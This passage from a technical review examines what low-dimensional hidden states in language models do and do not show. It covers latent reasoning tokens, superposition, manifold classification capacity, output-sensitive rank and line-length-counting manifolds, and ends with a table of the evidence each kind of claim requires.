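Coconut and CODI relied on their latent thoughts for mathematics but not for the graph questions. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also found that disturbing Coconut's latent thoughts had little effect, and described them as placeholders. Aswal and colleagues found that latent thoughts with little influence on the output often barely changed from step to step. Nearly identical vectors may therefore be harmless because the model does not use them. Where latent thoughts did matter, their influence was often concentrated in a few directions, so they could be useful despite being low-dimensional.

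A related experiment measured the rank of each latent thought separately. Larson (2026), in *The Gradient Does Not See Rank*, passed every latent thought in a version of CODI through a 16 × 16 matrix. Three runs on the same kind of graph question ended with effective ranks of about 4, 12 and 13, but all had accuracies of 79% to 83%, and the rank-4 run scored between the other two. Reducing every matrix to rank 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

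This could mean either that rank does not matter or that the latent thoughts do not matter. Larson applied a similar reduction to an ordinary GPT-2 model with no latent thoughts, and its accuracy also barely changed. Even random values at the affected positions made little difference, so the reduction alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Steering away from the current directions

Another approach changes the text while a model is solving a problem. In *Student Guides Teacher*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's hidden states can become confined to a few directions after a mistake, so that sampling again produces only variations of the same error. They measured the effective rank of the last-layer states over a moving window of 64 tokens, and compared the first and last 500 tokens of each solution to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Effective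 rank fell by 27% in long wrong solutions and 13% in long correct ones. In short solutions, it fell by 20% in wrong ones and 5% in correct ones.

This comparison partly controls for length but not for difficulty, because wrong solutions may come mostly from harder problems. The intervention provides a more direct test. It uses a main model, Qwen3-4B, and a weaker helper, Gemma-3-4B:

1. Take a wrong solution from the main model and cut it at the start of several steps.
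2. At each cut, sample short continuations from the main model and find the directions in which their hidden states vary most.
3. Have the helper write eight short fragments of eight tokens each, and run each one through the main model.
4. Insert the fragment whose hidden state lies furthest outside the main directions, and let the main model continue.

If z is a fragment's hidden state, μ is the average state of the main model's continuations and r is the part of z − μ outside the main directions, the score is approximately

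‖r‖ / ‖z − μ‖

Suppose the main model varies only along the first of two coordinates. A fragment with z − μ = (3, 4) scores 4/5, or 0.8, and one with (4, 3) scores 0.6.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on problems that the main model had failed when it always chose the most likely token. With 16 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, ordinary sampling solved 35.3% of them. Inserting a randomly chosen fragment from the helper raised this to 58.8%, and choosing the fragment by its geometric score raised it to 70.6%. These percentages match 6, 10 and 12 problems out of 17, so most of the gain came from inserting any fragment at all, and choosing it by score added only two problems. The method also beat ordinary sampling on four other sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500, where it solved 45.9% of the problems compared with 33.7%.

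A high score is weak evidence that a direction is unusual, because a random direction would also score high. In a worked example using a model with 2,560-dimensional hidden states, eight continuations define at most seven directions, so a random direction would score about 0.999. The helper's fragments scored lower, between 0.72 and 0.98.

The fragments can also supply new ideas. In the same example, most of the main model's continuations began by describing the geometry problem, while the winning fragment began assigning coordinates to a point. This suggests a different method, which could help regardless of its effect on the hidden states. A useful control would compare fragments that propose the same method in different words but have different scores. Measuring whether effective rank rises after the insertion, and whether it rises more in attempts that succeed, would also test the proposed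 explanation.

### When an intervention supports the degradation reading

An experiment that raises both dimension and accuracy does not by itself show that collapse had degraded the model. For example, removing massive activations raises entropy even if ordinary tokens already had distinct representations. A change in dimension also does not always affect what a model can do, since removing high-variance directions can leave quiz scores almost unchanged.

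The case is much stronger if researchers identify a specific distinction that the failing model has lost. For multiplication, they could test whether the running value is still decodable at any position that later layers can read. If it appears in early layers and then disappears as entropy falls, that would be evidence that the model lost the value, not that it failed to learn the calculation. The penalty should then preserve the running value, and replacing only that information in the repaired model should change its answers. Comparing the penalty with a method that speeds up learning without raising entropy would help rule out the possibility that the penalty works by making training easier.

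By this standard, the collapse caused by weak skip connections is the clearest example of degradation, although its cause was artificial. The failed Coconut model is the next clearest, because it apparently lost operator information it needed. The Seq-VCR results don't show that the model computed the carries and that collapse then erased them.

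## What dimension says about a model's capacity

It is tempting to read a low dimension as a low capacity, as if a model with narrow hidden states could represent or do little. But "capacity" can refer to at least four abilities, and each depends on dimension in its own way:

- Telling inputs apart. Different texts lead to different hidden states.
- Storing features. The hidden states record many separate properties of the text, such as its language or a carried digit.
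- Separating classes. A linear readout, which works like a linear probe, can divide the states into the groups a task requires.
- Supporting untested tasks. The hidden states would also serve tasks that the experiment leaves out.

A single fall in dimension can leave inputs distinguishable, make classes easier to separate and ruin an untested task, all at once.

### Telling inputs apart

The injectivity results showed that different prompts can have different states even in a very narrow cloud. The number of those states that later layers can distinguish depends on how finely the layers resolve each direction. Even ten directions with ten distinguishable levels each allow ten billion combinations.

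How much of a text someone can recover from a single state depends heavily on training. In experiments from *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, a new decoder received only the last-token state from a frozen network's last layer and learned to reproduce the original text of 512 tokens:

| Frozen network | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, untrained | 4.7% |
| Same design, trained to predict the next token | 5.0% |
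| Same design, trained to reproduce its input | 33.5% |
| Llama model with one billion parameters | 5.3% |

The three small transformers have the same width, so width cannot explain why the next-token model did so badly. Its vector could have held much more of the text, but training had not rewarded the model for storing it there. Text length also matters, since the decoder recovered 34.8% of the tokens from the Llama model when texts were only 16 tokens long.

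The other 95% of the text is not necessarily lost, because this test excludes the hidden states of earlier tokens and a better decoder might recover more.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. Their small network compresses n feature values x into m coordinates h and then tries to reconstruct them:

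h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When they were nearly always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

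A numerical example with the pentagon shows why rare features can share space. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, every feature vector has a squared length of 1.45, and every offset is −0.45. If only feature 1 is active, its readout is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Its two neighbours in the pentagon each receive 0.45, which the offset cancels. The other two readouts are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect.

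The scheme fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, their readouts drop to zero, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets a readout of 0.45. The network misses both active features and falsely detects feature 2. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of cases. At 1%, this happens in only about 0.1% of cases, so the errors matter little.

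If the five features are equally common, the hidden states in the pentagon have a participation ratio of exactly 2. This is the number of dimensions the states occupy, not the number of features that share them. Far more features can share a space with more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 randomly chosen directions would probably all lie within 6 degrees of perpendicular to each other, so any two would interfere only slightly.

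*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) instead counts features with a participation ratio of the lengths of the feature vectors, which is 5 for the pentagon. This requires a list of the features, which researchers have for a toy model because they created the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that they have no such list for a language model. Researchers therefore can't determine how many features a language model stores from any dimension they measure in it.

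Superposition helps less when a model needs many features at the same time. A long multiplication may involve several carries and partial products at once. If a single hidden state had to hold all of them in a form that a linear readout could recover, it would need roughly one dimension for each, so low dimension would be a constraint. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their toy results extend to real networks.

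### Compression can make classes easier to separate

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, calculated how many classes a linear readout can separate when each class is a cloud of points. The points in a cloud differ in ways the readout should ignore, such as how the same answer is worded.

Suppose P clouds lie at random in a space with N coordinates, and each cloud gets a random label, plus or minus. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can almost always separate all the plus clouds from all the minus clouds. If each cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2, so a flat boundary in a space with 4,096 coordinates can separate about 8,192 points.

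For larger clouds, let D be the dimension of each cloud and R its radius, as a fraction of the distance from the origin to the cloud's centre. The capacity follows from three steps:

1. Scale the readout's weights so that they have a typical size of 1 along any one direction. Within a cloud's D directions, the weights then have a combined length of about √D.
2. The cloud therefore reaches about R√D from its centre towards the boundary, and the centre has to stay at least that far away.
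3. Separating clouds is then like separating points with a safety margin κ, where κ = R√D / √(1 + R²). The divisor is close to 1 for small clouds.

The capacity for random points with margin κ satisfies

1/capacity = (1 + κ²) Φ(κ) + κ φ(κ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at κ and Φ is the area under it to the left of κ. At κ = 0 the right side is 0.5, which gives a capacity of 2. At κ = 1 it is 1.92, which gives 0.52. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) derives the manifold capacity again by another method.

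For clouds with a radius of 0.1 in a model 4,096 wide, the approximation gives:

| Dimension of each class | Margin κ | Capacity | Classes a readout can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a point) | 0 | 2.00 | 8,192 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.96 | about 3,950 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.52 | about 2,140 |
| 400 | 1.99 | 0.20 | about 830 |

Lowering the dimension within each class can raise a model's capacity to separate classes, but the effect also depends on the class's radius. If the dimension D falls from 100 to 25 while the radius R doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, R√D stays at 1 and the capacity barely changes. The participation ratio and effective rank don't depend on scale, so neither can determine this capacity alone.

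Size also affects which directions contribute to D. In one example from Chung and colleagues, a cloud had ten long directions and 190 others a tenth as long. When the cloud was small, its D was about 14. As it grew relative to its distance from the origin, D approached 200, because the short directions became long enough to restrict where the boundary could go.

Compression between classes does the opposite. If all the hidden states, including the class centres, lie in 100 of the 4,096 directions, N is effectively 100 and the readout can separate only 200 random points. Either kind of compression can lower the dimension of the pooled cloud, so researchers need to measure the spread within classes and the spread of the centres separately to tell whether a drop helps or hurts.

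The theory assumes random positions and random labels, whereas training arranges hidden states to fit particular labels. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the model's states collapsed to two points, which was enough to answer every question but made it impossible to divide the questions any other way.

### Tasks that nobody is testing

When the task changes, other divisions of the inputs matter. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) argues that neurons responding to combinations of variables give the brain a high-dimensional code, from which a linear readout can produce a huge number of responses. With a low-dimensional code, a linear readout cannot produce some of those responses.

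Suppose a hidden state records two yes-or-no facts, a and b, as two coordinates. The four possible states are the corners of a square. A straight line can produce 14 of the 16 ways to label the corners with plus or minus. The other two labellings separate the corners where exactly one fact is true from the corners where both or neither are true. If a third coordinate records whether both facts are true, a plane can produce all 16 labellings. The readout for "exactly one" is a + b − 2ab, where ab is the new coordinate.

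If the current task requires only a, removing both b and the third coordinate, ab, doesn't hurt the model's performance on that task. But the two removals affect later tasks differently. A later MLP can recompute ab from a and b, so a limit on linear readouts need not limit the whole model. Once b is gone from every state that later layers can access, however, none of them can recover it.

Dropping either coordinate reduces the dimension by one, so dimension alone does not distinguish the two removals. An experimenter who tests only *a* would also see no difference in accuracy.

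### Simple tests produce low dimensions

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain recordings, in which the activity of many neurons often occupies few dimensions. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, argue that the experiments' tasks are often too simple to produce higher-dimensional activity.

Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, develop the argument into an upper bound:

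dimension ≤ the smaller of (number of neurons) and C × (L₁/λ₁) × (L₂/λ₂) × …

Each L is the range of one task variable, such as the duration of a movement. Each λ is how far that variable must change before the neurons' activity becomes substantially different, and C is a constant of about 1. The second quantity is the task complexity.

Suppose an animal reaches in any direction around a circle, each reach lasts one second, and neural activity changes substantially every 0.2 seconds and every 90 degrees. The task complexity is then about 5 × 4 = 20. The recorded activity would have a dimension of at most about 20, whether the recording covered 100 neurons or a million. A more complex task could raise this limit. Gao and Ganguli report that recordings from monkeys reaching in one of eight directions support this explanation.

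Despite the bound, differences in dimension may have causes other than the task. *Characterizing the nonlinear structure of shared variability in cortical neuron populations* (2019) found that activity in the prefrontal cortex of awake animals making decisions took many more dimensions to describe than activity in the visual cortex of anaesthetised animals. The harder task might explain this, but so might activity unrelated to the task. A particular dimension also does not identify a mechanism, because even random networks can reproduce the observed values, according to *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026).

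The formula does not carry over directly to language models, because text has no obvious range or smoothness scale. The limit set by the number of points still applies. If researchers average hidden states within each of 13 question types, the averages can differ along at most 12 independent directions, however rich the model is.

This is another reason to be cautious about the comparison by Ma and colleagues, who call the dimension of a model's vocabulary embeddings its "expressive capacity". A single answer is a much simpler test than the whole vocabulary.

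A better test of a model's capacity would keep adding different kinds of tasks until the dimension stopped rising. If the dimension levelled off well below the limits set by the sample size, the model's width and the variety of the tasks, that would suggest a restriction in the model. The restriction would matter for ability only if performance also stopped improving.

### Directions that vary and directions that affect predictions

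All the spectral and nearest-neighbour measures describe how hidden states vary. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, measure how the model's output would respond if the states changed. For one predicted token, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the matrix J, which describes how a small change in the hidden states would alter each next-token score, leaving out any change that all the scores share.
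2. From the list of predicted probabilities p, compute F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. This matrix describes how strongly the probabilities respond to changes in the scores.
3. Combine them as K = JᵀFJ.

A small change δ in the hidden states alters the prediction by about ½ δᵀKδ, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. Directions with large eigenvalues of K affect the prediction strongly, while those with eigenvalues near zero hardly affect it. Mudarisov and colleagues call the participation ratio of these eigenvalues the effective observable rank.

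This output-sensitive dimension can describe completely different directions from the usual one. In the earlier two-coordinate example, "yes" has a score of x + y and "no" a score of x − y, and x varies a hundred times as much as y. When y is 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.88, and K is 0 along x and 0.42 along y. The covariance matrix and K both have a participation ratio of about 1, even though nearly all the variance lies along x and all the sensitivity along y.

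Mudarisov and colleagues tested models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. At almost every layer, moving the hidden states in a sensitive direction changed the prediction orders of magnitude more than moving them equally far in an insensitive one. The effective observable rank stayed far below the model's width but grew gradually with depth. This is compatible with the falling intrinsic dimension that Ma and colleagues found along generated answers, because the output can become sensitive to more directions even as the states vary in fewer ways.

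There is also some evidence that K is useful for compressing models. The researchers trained smaller versions to imitate the originals and penalised errors more heavily in sensitive directions. The heavier penalties improved predictions in 10 of 14 comparisons with one training objective and 9 of 14 with another, but made them worse on average with a third.

The effective observable rank does not measure everything the model knows. If only two next tokens are plausible, F has essentially one eigenvalue above zero, so the rank for that prediction is about 1 whatever else the hidden states contain. A direction can also determine a later token without affecting the next one, as a direction encoding a carried digit might. Because J covers the hidden states of all the tokens so far, repeating the calculation for later target tokens could reveal such directions.

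### A low-dimensional curve with a known function

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) traces what one low-dimensional structure does when Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit, although it receives only tokens.

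Averaging the hidden states after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points along a twisting curve. Six directions account for 95% of the variance among these averages, though the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. Both figures describe the averages, so individual hidden states can still vary in many other directions.

Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace containing the curve had a large effect on prediction error only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

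The curve needs more than one dimension partly to keep the counts distinct. On a straight line, keeping 150 counts clearly apart would require some very long vectors, and normalisation would remove much of the difference in length. Bending the curve through more directions separates the counts without long vectors. For example, if the counts lie evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. Adding waves that go around two and three times, then rescaling every vector to length 1, makes the curve occupy six directions instead of two and puts neighbours 0.090 apart.

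The extra dimensions also help the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head rotates the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is then strongest just before the line is full. With only one dimension, the head could do little more than multiply the count by the width. That product rises steadily with the count, so it wouldn't indicate when the line is nearly full.

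In later layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. This arrangement makes line breaks easier to predict because a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. A boundary based on just three dimensions of the averaged hidden states predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

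Gurnee and colleagues warn that the six directions that encode the count may also encode other features, because features can share a subspace through superposition. They consider this less likely here because the count is active almost all the time.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Three directions accounted for 96.8% of the variance of the average states. Removing those three sharply increased the error in line breaks, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

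They then trained the model to bring its hidden states closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct output. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks. But when they copied just the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Training on the helix had evidently also changed other directions that affected the error.

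The same thing happened with questions such as which month comes four months after June. Training on the geometry raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved coordinates into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions most changed by training recovered most of the gain. A low-dimensional structure can therefore be necessary for a task without containing the whole computation.

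### What each claim requires

A low dimension can prompt any of the claims in this table, but each needs further evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| "This task uses few directions" | Keeping only those directions preserves performance on varied examples, and removing them does more harm than removing equally many random ones | A low effective dimension, or a few directions with most of the variance |
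| "The model stores few features" | A list of candidate features, and tests showing that most of them are absent even when they occur one at a time | A low participation ratio, which superposition can produce with many features |
| "Compression makes the classes easier to separate" | A smaller R√D within classes, centres that stay well spread, and better accuracy for the readout | A lower dimension for all the classes pooled together |
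| "Information was lost" | A needed distinction that earlier states contain, that strong decoders cannot recover from any state later layers can reach, and whose absence leads to errors | One failed linear probe, or poor recovery from the last token alone |
| "The model could not do more" | Performance that stops improving on harder and more varied tasks despite better prompts and further training, with dimension levelling off below the limits set by the tasks and the sample | A low dimension on one simple task |
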